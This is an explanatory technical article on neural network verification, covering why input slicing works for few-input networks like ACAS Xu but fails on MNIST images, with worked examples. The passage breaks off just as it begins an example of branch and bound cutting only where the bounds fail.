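# Input slicing in neural network verification: why it fails on images, and slicing at an intermediate layer instead

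## What a verifier proves and what a slice is

Neural network verification mathematically proves that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. The set usually holds infinitely many inputs, so the verifier (the program that looks for the proof) analyzes whole regions of inputs instead of trying them one at a time. When a region is too large for the analysis to give a clear answer, the verifier can cut it into smaller regions, called slices, and work on each slice separately.

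Slicing the inputs works for networks that take about five numbers but fails for networks that take an image, where every pixel is an input. In 2021 the computer scientists Ori Lahav and Guy Katz suggested slicing at a layer in the middle of the network, one with fewer neurons than the input has pixels. They called the idea a speculation and did not test it. Judging whether it could work requires some background, most of it simple arithmetic.

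### Layers, ReLUs and phases

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

The simple function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has two straight pieces, and the phase of a ReLU neuron is the piece it is on. The neuron is active when z is positive and the output equals z, and inactive when z is negative and the output is 0. Either label works when z is zero.

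Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the network is a single linear function of its input, and linear programming (the standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) can answer questions about it quickly. Verification is hard because n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of phases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks, reported that this exponential growth is a problem in practice as well as in theory, and that general-purpose solvers which enumerate the combinations can therefore handle only very small networks.

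### The verification query

A verification query consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier tries to prove that every allowed input produces an output that meets the condition. A single counterexample, meaning an allowed input whose output breaks the condition, disproves this.

For images, the usual query is about robustness. Given a picture that the network correctly labels as a 7, can the label change if each pixel changes by at most some small amount ε? The allowed images form a perturbation ball of radius ε in the L-infinity norm, which measures the distance between two images as their largest difference at any pixel. This ball is shaped like a box, because each pixel varies within its own range independently of the others. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls this shape a hyperrectangle. The output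 condition is that the score for 7 stays above the scores for the other nine digits. A proof covers only the images in this ball, so it doesn't show that the network labels other handwritten 7s correctly.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce the output condition to one number. They append a few layers to the network so that the property holds exactly when the new output is positive for all allowed inputs. For the 7, that output can be the score for 7 minus the highest score among the other digits. Verifying the property then means showing that the output's minimum over the allowed inputs is above zero, or above the threshold in the query.

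### Soundness, completeness and hardness

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. Liu and colleagues define a verifier as complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

The tools in the field's yearly competition differ in what they guarantee. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe thirteen of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, searches briefly for a counterexample and then computes bounds on the output. It is incomplete because it returns "unknown" if the bounds do not settle the matter. SobolBox estimates the output range from sampled inputs. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence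 but unsound, because the worst input may lie between the samples. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

Most soundness arguments assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary can pass or fail depending on numerical details of how the network runs.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and finding one would prove that P equals NP. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in their proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a counterexample and checked it by running the network, but they didn't show that some counterexample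 can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess each ReLU's phase, which leaves only a linear program to solve.

It follows from their work that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but that it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. A large number of inputs is therefore not enough by itself to make a query hard, though it can defeat a method that works by cutting up the inputs.

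### Bounds from interval arithmetic

A bound is a guaranteed lower or upper limit on a neuron's value over a region, though it may be looser than the true limit. If the lower bound on the output exceeds the threshold, the proof is finished.

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get bounds. It starts from a range for each input and moves through the network one layer at a time. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of every incoming value with a positive weight and the upper limit of every incoming value with a negative weight. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of the neuron's output.

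This procedure does not track which values depend on the same input. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that computes 2x in one neuron and −x in another, then adds them. The sum is x, so for x in [0, 1] the true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic instead adds [0, 2] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 2]. The lower bound of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. This effect is called the dependency problem.

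Smaller regions reduce the overshoot. If we cut [0, 1] in half, the same calculation gives [−0.5, 1] on the left half and [0, 1.5] on the right. Together they cover [−0.5, 1.5], so the overshoot at each end drops from 1 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues combine cutting with a second method, which carries the formulas 2x and −x forward and puts in numbers only at the end. In this example, the second method gives the exact answer without cutting.

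### The running example

The next network, constructed for this text, isolates the same difficulty and allows any number of inputs. It takes d inputs, x1 to xd, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and computes

s = x1 + … + xd

a = ReLU(s)

b = ReLU(−s)

y = −a − b

The task is to prove that y > −1.25d for every allowed input. The design comes from a two-input example by Bunel and colleagues, who let each input range over [−2, 2] and try to prove that y > −5. Their example is the case d = 2 at twice the scale.

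At most one of a and b can be above zero, so y is −|s|. Its true minimum is −d, which occurs when all the inputs are 1 or all are −1, so the property holds with a margin. Interval arithmetic still fails to prove it. Since s lies in [−d, d], a and b each lie in [0, d], which gives only the bound y ≥ −2d. The output cannot reach −2d, because a and b would both have to equal d, which would require s to be d and −d at once.

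### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps the link between a neuron's input and its output, at the price of some approximation. Suppose z is the number going into a ReLU, r is the number coming out, and the computed bounds on z are l and u. If u is at most zero the neuron is inactive over the whole region, and if l is at least zero it is active over the whole region. Either way it behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the bounds allow both phases, and the neuron is unstable. For that case Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with three linear constraints:

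r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together the constraints describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Every true input-output pair of the neuron lies in the triangle, so a minimum computed over the triangle is a valid lower bound. Because the constraints are linear, a linear program can find that minimum.

On the running example, the triangle gives the exact minimum without any slicing. With l = −d and u = d, the upper constraints are a ≤ (d + s)/2 and b ≤ (d − s)/2. Adding them cancels s and leaves a + b ≤ d, so y ≥ −d. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 as the corresponding bound for their version, which must be a mistake, since x1 = x2 = 2 gives y = −4.) The example needs slices only when the bounds come from plain interval arithmetic, so its slice counts don't predict how many slices a verifier with better bounds would need. The example is useful because everything in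 it can be worked out by hand.

The triangle is an approximation. When s = 0, a and b are both 0, but the triangles allow each of them to be d/2. This slack does not affect the bound here because the worst case occurs elsewhere. In a deeper network, it carries over into the next layer's bounds, and the final bound may fall below the threshold even though the property is true. The gap between the triangle and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). It shrinks as the range of z narrows and disappears once l or u reaches zero.

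Many verifiers simplify the triangle by keeping its upper line and using a single adjustable lower line. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the lower line is r ≥ αz, and the verifier can set the slope α anywhere between 0 and 1 to get the best final bound. The proof for the running example uses only the upper lines, so it still holds without changes.

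### Branch and bound

Bounds alone leave some true properties unproved, so verifiers also split the problem into smaller ones. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers alternate between splitting and bounding, a method called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines this method with linear bounds on GPUs.

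The verifier keeps a list of regions that still need a proof, starting with the whole allowed set. It takes a region off the list and computes a lower bound on the output there. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the region cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier drops it. Otherwise, it can run the network on a few points from the region. If one breaks the condition, the verifier has a counterexample and stops. If none does, it splits the region and puts the parts back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

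Here is the loop on the running example with d = 2, where the threshold is −2.5 and the bounds come from interval arithmetic:

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Range of s | Lower bound on y | Above −2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | −4 | no, split x1 |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 1] | −3 | no, split x2 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 2] | −3 | no, split x2 |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−2, 0] | −2 | yes |
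| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | −2 | yes |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | −2 | yes |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | −2 | yes |

The verifier computes seven bounds and ends with four slices. In the slices where both inputs have the same sign, s cannot change sign, so one of the two neurons is always inactive and the dependency problem disappears. In the slices where the signs differ, both neurons are still unstable, but the range of s is narrow enough that the loose bound is sufficient. If the task had been to prove y > −1.9, running the network on the corner x1 = x2 = 1 would have given y = −2, a counterexample.

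A slice is a box with a range for each coordinate. Input slicing, also called input splitting, bisection or partitioning, makes slices by restricting the ranges of the input neurons. Proving the property on each of the four slices in the table proves it for the whole square because the slices cover the square. Any gap between them, however thin, would make the verifier unsound. The simplest rule for choosing where to cut is to halve the longest side of the box, as Bunel and colleagues do in one of their algorithms. A verifier can also split on the phase of a hidden neuron. Some researchers use slices for a different purpose, to make the network smaller.

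Wang and colleagues prove that repeated halving brings interval bounds arbitrarily close to the true range in a finite number of steps. This method can therefore eventually prove any property that holds with a positive margin, but the theorem doesn't give the number of slices needed.

### The standard test cases: ACAS Xu and MNIST

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version stored its decisions in a table of about two gigabytes, and its developers produced a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks. According to Katz and colleagues, each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks applies. The network scores five possible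 pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers.

A typical query is to prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Its allowed set is a substantial region of possible encounters, much larger than a small ball around one of them. ACAS Xu is still in the competition, and the 2026 round included 186 queries about it, each with a 116-second limit. Ladner and colleagues note that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished.

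MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) calls it an introductory problem for verification benchmarks. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so a network that reads it has 784 inputs. The digit classifiers in these tests are small for image recognition but much larger than the ACAS Xu networks. For example, one in the 2026 competition has seven hidden layers of 250 ReLU neurons each.

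Most MNIST queries are about robustness. The tests in *PEREGRiNN* (2020), which introduced a verifier of that name, are typical. They use 50 test images and networks with hidden layers of 256 neurons, and check whether the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 0.02 or 0.05. The allowed set is then a box in which each of the 784 pixels has its own range, at most 0.04 or 0.1 wide.

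## Input slicing on networks with few inputs

Input slicing suits the five-input ACAS Xu networks because queries about them cover large regions, which one round of bounds rarely settles. Wang and colleagues sliced the inputs to prove properties of these networks. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, sliced the inputs to replace one network with many smaller ones.

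### How ReluVal proves a property

Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, runs branch and bound on the inputs. When the bounds on a box do not prove the property, it tests the midpoint for a counterexample and then halves the box along one input.

Wang and colleagues explain the method on a toy steering network with two inputs, a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives ranges of [11, 27] and [5, 11] for the hidden neurons and [0, 22] for the output. The dependency problem makes the output range too loose to prove the limit of 20.

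ReluVal counters this by giving every neuron two linear formulas in the network's inputs, a lower bound and an upper bound on the neuron's value. Wang and colleagues call the pair a symbolic interval. Weighted sums combine these formulas by the same sign rule as in interval arithmetic. In the toy network, both hidden neurons are always active, so the formulas stay exact. The output is x + 2y and its range is [6, 16], which completes the proof without cutting the input region.

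Unstable neurons undermine this approach. If a neuron is active over the whole box, ReluVal keeps both formulas, and if it is inactive, ReluVal sets both to zero. If the neuron is unstable, ReluVal sets the lower formula to zero. If the upper formula can go negative, ReluVal also replaces it with its largest value, a constant that no longer depends on the inputs. In the running example with s = x1 + … + xd, a and b are unstable over the full box, so both upper formulas become the number d. The bound on y is −2d, no better than with interval arithmetic, and for d = 2 ReluVal would still end with the four slices in the earlier table.

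Cutting the box makes more neurons stable, so ReluVal keeps more formulas, but how much this helps depends on which input it cuts. Suppose we use only interval arithmetic on the toy network. Halving y gives output ranges of [2, 16] and [6, 20], which prove the property. Halving x gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], which do not.

ReluVal halves the range of the input with the largest product of gradient and width. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes, and it varies over the box because the phases vary. ReluVal therefore computes a range for it by working backwards from the output, with a slope of 1 for each active neuron, 0 for each inactive neuron and the interval [0, 1] for each unstable one. It then multiplies the steepest possible gradient for each input by the width of that input's range. In the toy network the products are 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for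 y, so ReluVal halves the range of y.

The same gradient ranges can make cutting an input unnecessary. If the gradient for an input is always positive or always negative over the whole box, the output only rises or only falls as that input grows. Either way, if a value in the middle of the range breaks the property, one of the two end values does too. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two end values and never cuts that input. Both gradients in the toy network are positive, so the output is largest at x = 6 and y = 5, where it is 16.

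### ReluVal on ACAS Xu

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on fifteen ACAS Xu properties, ten from the Reluplex paper and five of their own. One of the ten concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the drone, and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. Reluplex had not finished checking this property across all 45 networks after more than five days, while ReluVal proved it in about four hours.

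Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the gains varied widely between properties. On one property, which they checked on 34 networks, ReluVal took 117,243 seconds and Reluplex 123,420. On another, ReluVal took a tenth of a second and Reluplex 43 minutes, a speedup of 24,580 times. Across all fifteen properties, ReluVal took about 49 hours in total and Reluplex at least 420, because it hit its time limit on several of them. ReluVal was therefore at least 8.5 times faster in total time. Some of the speedup probably comes from parallel hardware, since different processor cores can check different slices, while the work of solvers like Reluplex is hard to split up.

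ReluVal rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding cannot make its ranges too narrow. Rounding errors had caused Reluplex to report false counterexamples on two networks, so Wang and colleagues left those networks out of one comparison.

They also measured how much each part of ReluVal contributes. The depth of a slice is the number of successive cuts that produced it. Compared with plain interval arithmetic, symbolic intervals reduced the average depth by up to 49% and the running time by up to 99.99%. The time can fall much more than the depth because the number of slices can double with each level. Ten levels can produce about a thousand slices, and twenty about a million. Choosing which input to cut by gradient times width, instead of in a fixed order, reduced the average depth by 11% and the time by up to 96%. The check for monotonic inputs hardly changed the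 depth but saved 17% of the time.

ReluVal can also map where a property fails, by continuing to cut slices that contain counterexamples. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four of the five inputs and let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn at every distance. ReluVal cut the range into about 262,000 slices, proved 163,915 of them safe and found that all the counterexamples were at distances above 6,402. An engineer could then restrict the network to shorter distances. The number of slices was very large for a single free input because Wang and colleagues allowed cuts down to a width of one millionth.

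### Slicing a network into many small ones

Lahav and Katz wanted to make networks smaller and faster, for example on devices with little computing power. Their method removes neurons that a verifier has proved unnecessary. If a ReLU neuron is inactive for every allowed input, its output is always zero and the method can delete it. If the neuron is always active, its output is a weighted sum. The method can combine this sum with the weighted sums in the next layer, connect that layer directly to the previous one and delete the neuron. Neither step changes the network's output for those inputs.

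Few neurons keep one phase over the whole input domain. Across the 45 ACAS Xu networks, Lahav and Katz could remove 4.0% of the neurons as always inactive and another 0.2% as always active. Replacing nearly stable neurons with straight lines raised the total to only 4.6%, with a guaranteed output error of at most 2.64. A looser setting reached 4.9%, but the error bound rose to 525.

Slicing makes many more neurons removable. Lahav and Katz cut the domain into slices, make a copy of the network for each slice, and simplify each copy using only the inputs in its slice. To process an input, the program finds the slice that contains it and runs the simplified copy for that slice.

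In the running example with d = 2, s is never negative in the slice where both inputs lie in [0, 1], so a is always active and b is always inactive. The network there reduces to y = −x1 − x2, with no ReLUs left. The slice where both inputs lie in [−1, 0] reduces to y = x1 + x2. In the two mixed slices, s can have either sign, so both neurons must stay. With further cutting, only the slices that cross the line x1 + x2 = 0 would still need ReLUs, but some slices would always cross it.

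For the experiment, Lahav and Katz cut the range of each ACAS Xu input into eight equal parts, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 slices. The simplification of each slice then had three steps:

1. An optimisation solver computed bounds on every neuron, with a limit of 10 seconds per query, and the program removed every neuron whose bounds fixed its phase.
2. The program ran the network on 100,000 random inputs from the slice. A neuron that showed both phases could not have a fixed phase, so it needed no further check of that kind.
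3. Marabou, a verifier, tried to prove that the remaining candidates were removable, with a limit of four hours per query.

The first step alone, run on all 32,768 slices, removed an average of 67.3% of the neurons per slice. Lahav and Katz ran the full process on a random sample of 50 slices (the number is 10 in a chart of the same breakdown), and it removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. Neurons with a fixed phase accounted for 70.2 percentage points of that 82.5%, compared with 4.2% over the whole domain.

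The other 12.3 points came with a weaker guarantee. Removing these neurons may change the output scores, but Marabou proved that the winning advice stays the same for every input in the slice. That is enough for a system that only acts on the advice, but not for one that uses the scores. Another 7.2% of the neurons might have been removable, but Marabou ran out of time before finding an answer.

The first step found nearly all the neurons with a fixed phase. In the sample, the solver's bounds accounted for 68.5 of the 70.2 points. Marabou, the computationally intensive part of the process, added only 1.7, although the 12.3 points for the winning advice depended on it.

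In some slices, the process removed every ReLU neuron and left a single linear function of the five inputs, while in another it removed only 58% of them. Lahav and Katz concluded that the network computes a simpler function in some regions than in others. The running example has the same difference between slices that the line s = 0 crosses and slices that it misses.

The slices take much more storage than the original network. Lahav and Katz recommend the method where space is plentiful and speed is crucial, but do not say how much space it needs. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. Even if every slice reduced to a linear function, each would need 30 numbers (25 weights and 5 constants). Storing 32,768 such functions takes about 983,000 numbers, 74 times as many as the original network, and slices that keep some ReLUs need more. This partly defeats the purpose of the ACAS Xu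 networks, which was to replace a very large table with something compact.

Slicing also takes a lot of computation, since finding two bounds for each of 300 neurons in 32,768 slices requires almost 20 million queries. Lahav and Katz expected image networks to need a prohibitive number of slices, so they suggested slicing at an intermediate layer.

Their grid is uniform, whereas ReluVal cuts only where its bounds are too loose. A uniform grid wastes slices on regions where the network is already simple, but it makes the right slice quick to find at run time, because the program only has to check which of eight ranges each input falls in.

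### Input slicing in 2025 and 2026

Input slicing is still the usual choice for control networks with few inputs. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) compared it with phase splitting, which divides a problem by the phase of a hidden neuron, in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, a shape that records how the values depend on shared quantities and so avoids much of the dependency problem. A constrained zonotope adds linear inequalities, which make it tighter but slower to compute.

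The table shows how many queries PyRAT settled, by proof or counterexample, using constrained zonotopes throughout. The times are totals for each set of queries.

| Networks | Inputs | Queries | No splitting | Input slicing | Phase splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring line failure detection | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 (140 s) | 4 (95 s) |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 10 | 60 (192 s) | 19 (2,521 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 55 | 185 (2,921 s) | 125 (11,022 s) |

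Lemesle and colleagues attribute the advantage on the last two sets to the small number of inputs. A LinearizeNN query has four inputs but up to 500 unstable neurons, so there are far fewer inputs to slice than neurons to split. The mooring network, which detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms, has seven inputs and only 75 hidden neurons, and phase splitting did somewhat better there. But with plain zonotopes, input slicing also took 95 seconds. On the hardest of the four mooring properties, it needed 10,113 rounds of bound computation instead of 2,967, but each round was about five times faster.

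By contrast, input slicing did not help on image networks. On 100 queries about small colour photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, each with 3,072 inputs, PyRAT proved 8 properties without splitting, and input slicing added none.

Control systems raise another difficulty because the network's output changes the system's state, which becomes the network's next input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify the whole loop by chaining copies of the network and of the system's equations, one pair for each time step. Ordinary input slicing cuts only the set of starting states. Their verifier, CLIPPER, can also cut the set of states at later steps and split on the network's neurons.

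Akinwande and colleagues compared the two ways of cutting states on two control problems, using 96 pieces for each method. Allowing cuts at later steps made the final set of states 1.4 times smaller on one problem, in 25% more time, and 1.7 times smaller on the other, in 15% more time. The comparison does not show which method would give smaller sets in the same time. On a competition suite of 12 problems with 2 to 12 state variables, CLIPPER produced a result for 10, while the best of the other tools did so for 8.

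### Choosing which input to cut

Many current rules resemble ReluVal's. PyRAT multiplies the width of each input's range by the input's influence on the output, which it gets from the zonotope. Halving the longest side takes almost no computation but doesn't take the network into account. Akinwande and colleagues describe a common alternative, also from Bunel and colleagues, that estimates how much each possible cut would improve the bound, often from coefficients the verifier has already computed.

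The absolute values of these coefficients are shadow prices, the linear programming term for the change in an optimum per unit of change in a constraint. Suppose a verifier has found that the output is at least a1x1 + … + anxn + c everywhere in a slice. This formula is smallest at a corner of the slice, where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. Moving that limit of xi inward by one unit raises the bound by |ai|. Multiplying |ai| by the width of xi's range gives the most that narrowing xi could raise the bound if the formula stayed the same.

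But cutting a slice in two leaves the worst corner in one of the halves, where the old formula gives the same bound as before. The bound there improves only if the verifier computes a new formula, which can be tighter because narrower ranges leave fewer unstable neurons and smaller triangles around those that remain. A shadow price does not measure this effect, so an input with a high shadow price may still be a poor one to cut.

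*Out of the Shadows* (2025) similarly objects that rules based on the network's local gradient ignore how a cut affects the looseness of the bounds. It proposes measuring how much each input contributes to the size of the computed output set and cutting the input that contributes most. The rule also scores the approximation error at each unstable neuron, so the verifier can compare input cuts with phase splits on one scale. This rule did better than the local gradient on both sets of queries tested, ACAS Xu and the language benchmark safenlp.

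### Getting more out of each slice

Verifiers can also reduce the number of slices by reusing work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* does this for Lyapunov certificates, which prove that a controlled system settles into its target state. The certificate is a function of the state whose value must keep falling as the system runs, and the verifier has to check this over a whole region of states. If it runs out of time, it splits the region in two by halving the widest input range. It keeps the conflicts it has already found, which are combinations of phases that cannot lead to a counterexample. These remain valid in both halves because each half contains only inputs from the original region.

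*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) saves work by discarding the part of a slice that is already proved. Suppose the slice is the unit square, the output must be at least zero, and the verifier has found that the output is at least x1 + x2 − 0.5. The lowest value of this formula is −0.5, so an ordinary verifier would cut the slice in half and start again on both halves. But the formula already proves the property wherever x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, so any counterexample must lie in the remaining triangle. That triangle fits in a square with sides of 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the slice before cutting the rest.

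Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. The computation for one inequality grows linearly with the number of inputs. They also found it useful to cut the slice first and then clip each half with the formula from the whole slice, because the clipped box can then fit each half more closely.

A second version, complete clipping, uses the exact inequality instead of a box around it, and applies it when computing bounds on hidden neurons. Each bound is then the optimum of a small linear program. With one inequality, Zhou and colleagues only need to find a single number, the inequality's Lagrange multiplier, which they find exactly by sorting one candidate value per input. With several inequalities, they adjust one multiplier at a time. In their tests, a round of this took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver that they stopped after ten iterations.

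Both versions run inside α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu, the verifier needed 7.2 million subproblems without clipping, 2.6 million with relaxed clipping after each cut and 1.5 million with complete clipping. Relaxed clipping was the fastest at 150 seconds, compared with 169 for complete clipping and 281 without clipping. On lsnc, a set of queries about Lyapunov conditions, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On nn4sys, a set about networks used inside computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time.

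The hardest tests involved a controller for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The property had to hold over a large region of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days. Relaxed clipping completed the proof in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. For an even larger region, only complete clipping finished in time, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

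## Why the number of slices grows with the number of inputs

The largest proof about the drone controller took 2.6 billion subproblems, or about 2³¹. Halving an input's range doubles the number of slices, so on an image, 2³¹ slices would be enough to halve the ranges of 31 pixels once each. That is little more than one row of an MNIST digit, since each row has 28 pixels.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) built both input slicing and phase splitting into Marabou. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, they report that input slicing does reasonably well on ACAS Xu but does not scale to networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs. They attribute this to the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in computation as the number of dimensions rises. With many inputs, they explain, narrowing the range of just one rarely fixes the phase of a ReLU. The full argument has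 several steps, some of which hold only for certain ways of computing bounds.

### Counting the slices

If a verifier cuts the range of each of d inputs into k pieces, each combination of one piece per input is a slice, so there are kᵈ slices. Lahav and Katz's grid cuts each of five inputs into eight pieces, which makes 32,768 slices. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two pieces per pixel make 2⁷⁸⁴ slices, or about 10²³⁶. A computer that checked a trillion slices per second would need about 10²²⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

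This arithmetic describes a full grid. If inputs are cut into different numbers of pieces, the total is the product of those numbers, and an uncut input contributes a factor of one. A proof that required cutting only ten pixels, once each, would need 1,024 slices however large the image was. The count is therefore a problem only if a proof requires cuts in a large share of the inputs.

### How fine the slices have to be

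Wang and colleagues cut the range of each input into N equal pieces and take the union of the output ranges that interval arithmetic computes for the resulting boxes. By their convergence theorem, this union is wider than the true output range by at most 2Lw/N. Here w is the width of the whole allowed set along its widest side, and L is a number such that interval arithmetic never gives a box an output range more than L times as wide as the box's widest side.

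The printed formula for the union is wrong because it uses the same index for every input. It combines the first piece of x1 with the first piece of x2, the second with the second, and so on, which gives only N boxes along the diagonal of the domain. With two inputs in [−1, 1] and N = 2, the formula includes the squares [−1, 0] × [−1, 0] and [0, 1] × [0, 1] but omits the other two quarters. For a network that computes x1 − x2, both squares give the range [−1, 1], although the true range is [−2, 2]. A verifier that followed the formula literally would be unsound. ReluVal keeps both halves of every box it cuts, so the mistake is only in the formula.

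With a separate index for each input, there are Nᵈ boxes, and together they cover the whole domain. The theorem then has a short proof. Each box has sides of at most w/N, so its computed range is at most Lw/N wide. That range contains the network's true output at every point in the box, so it extends beyond the true output range by at most Lw/N at either end. The same is true of the union of the computed ranges, which is therefore at most 2Lw/N wider than the true output range.

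Doubling N halves this limit on the error but multiplies the number of boxes by 2ᵈ, which is 32 for ACAS Xu and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image.

The theorem shows only that a certain number of slices is enough. Proving that images need impossibly many slices would take a different argument, one that gives a lower limit. In the running example, which asks for a proof that y > −1.25d, L is d and w is 2. The computed lower bound is then at most 2d/N below the true minimum, and the property holds with a margin of d/4, so nine pieces per input are guaranteed to suffice. For d = 5 that makes 59,049 slices, but 16 are enough. Halving four of the five inputs once each produces these 16 slices, and interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −6 or better in every one, above the threshold of −6.25.

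Wang and colleagues also expect slicing to converge faster on stable networks, because these have a low Lipschitz constant (the steepest rate at which the output can change as the input changes). But the L in the theorem describes the interval calculation, and it can be much larger than the network's own constant. For example, a network that computes 101x in one neuron and −100x in another, then adds them, has a slope of 1, but interval arithmetic gives it an output range 201 times as wide as the input range.

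### How little one cut achieves

If a neuron adds up d inputs with equal weights, and the inputs all have ranges of the same width, each input accounts for 1/d of the width of the neuron's range. Halving one input's range therefore narrows the neuron's range by 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for 784. To make the neuron's range half as wide, a verifier has to halve every input's range, which produces 2ᵈ slices.

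Slicing helps least when the weights are equal. When they are unequal, some input accounts for more than 1/d of the range's width, and a verifier that cuts this input first narrows the range more. If one input accounted for half of the width, halving that input's interval would narrow the range by a quarter, whether there were five inputs or 784. So the calculation applies to neurons that combine many pixels with similar influence, and it underestimates the benefit of slicing for neurons that depend mainly on a few.

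Narrowing a neuron's range helps most when it fixes the neuron's phase, and fixing the phase also gets harder as inputs are added. In the running example, s = x1 + … + xd, with each input in [−1, 1]. If every range is cut into eight pieces, as Lahav and Katz did, s can have either sign in 8 of the 64 slices (12.5%) with two inputs, and in 9,680 of the 32,768 slices (29.5%) with five. With 784 inputs, s can have either sign in all but about one slice in a billion.

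In a typical slice, some inputs are in high pieces and others in low ones, so their positions largely cancel and the midpoint of the range of s stays close to zero. With 784 inputs, the midpoint is usually within about 16 of zero. But the widths of the pieces add up, and since each piece is 0.25 wide, the range extends 98 on either side of its midpoint. Even a grid of 8⁷⁸⁴ slices would therefore leave both ReLUs of the running example unstable in almost every slice.

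Bunel and colleagues give two other reasons why input slicing struggles on large networks, one of which is the work of choosing a cut. Their rule estimates the benefit of every possible cut, which takes two quick calculations per input, or 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for an MNIST image. This slows each step, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so it cannot explain why the number of slices grows exponentially.

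Their other reason can't be the main explanation either. They say that inputs make up a small share of the places where a verifier could split a large network, since every unstable ReLU is also a candidate. But input slicing works well on an ACAS Xu network, where inputs are less than 2% of the candidates. In the MNIST network that Wang and colleagues tested, which has 784 inputs and 1,024 ReLUs, inputs are 43% of the candidates.

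### Cutting only where the bounds fail

The counts above assume a full grid, which verifiers don't build. Branch and bound cuts a slice only if its bounds are too loose, and it can choose a different input to cut in each slice. The running example shows how many slices this can save. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic and always cuts a range in half.

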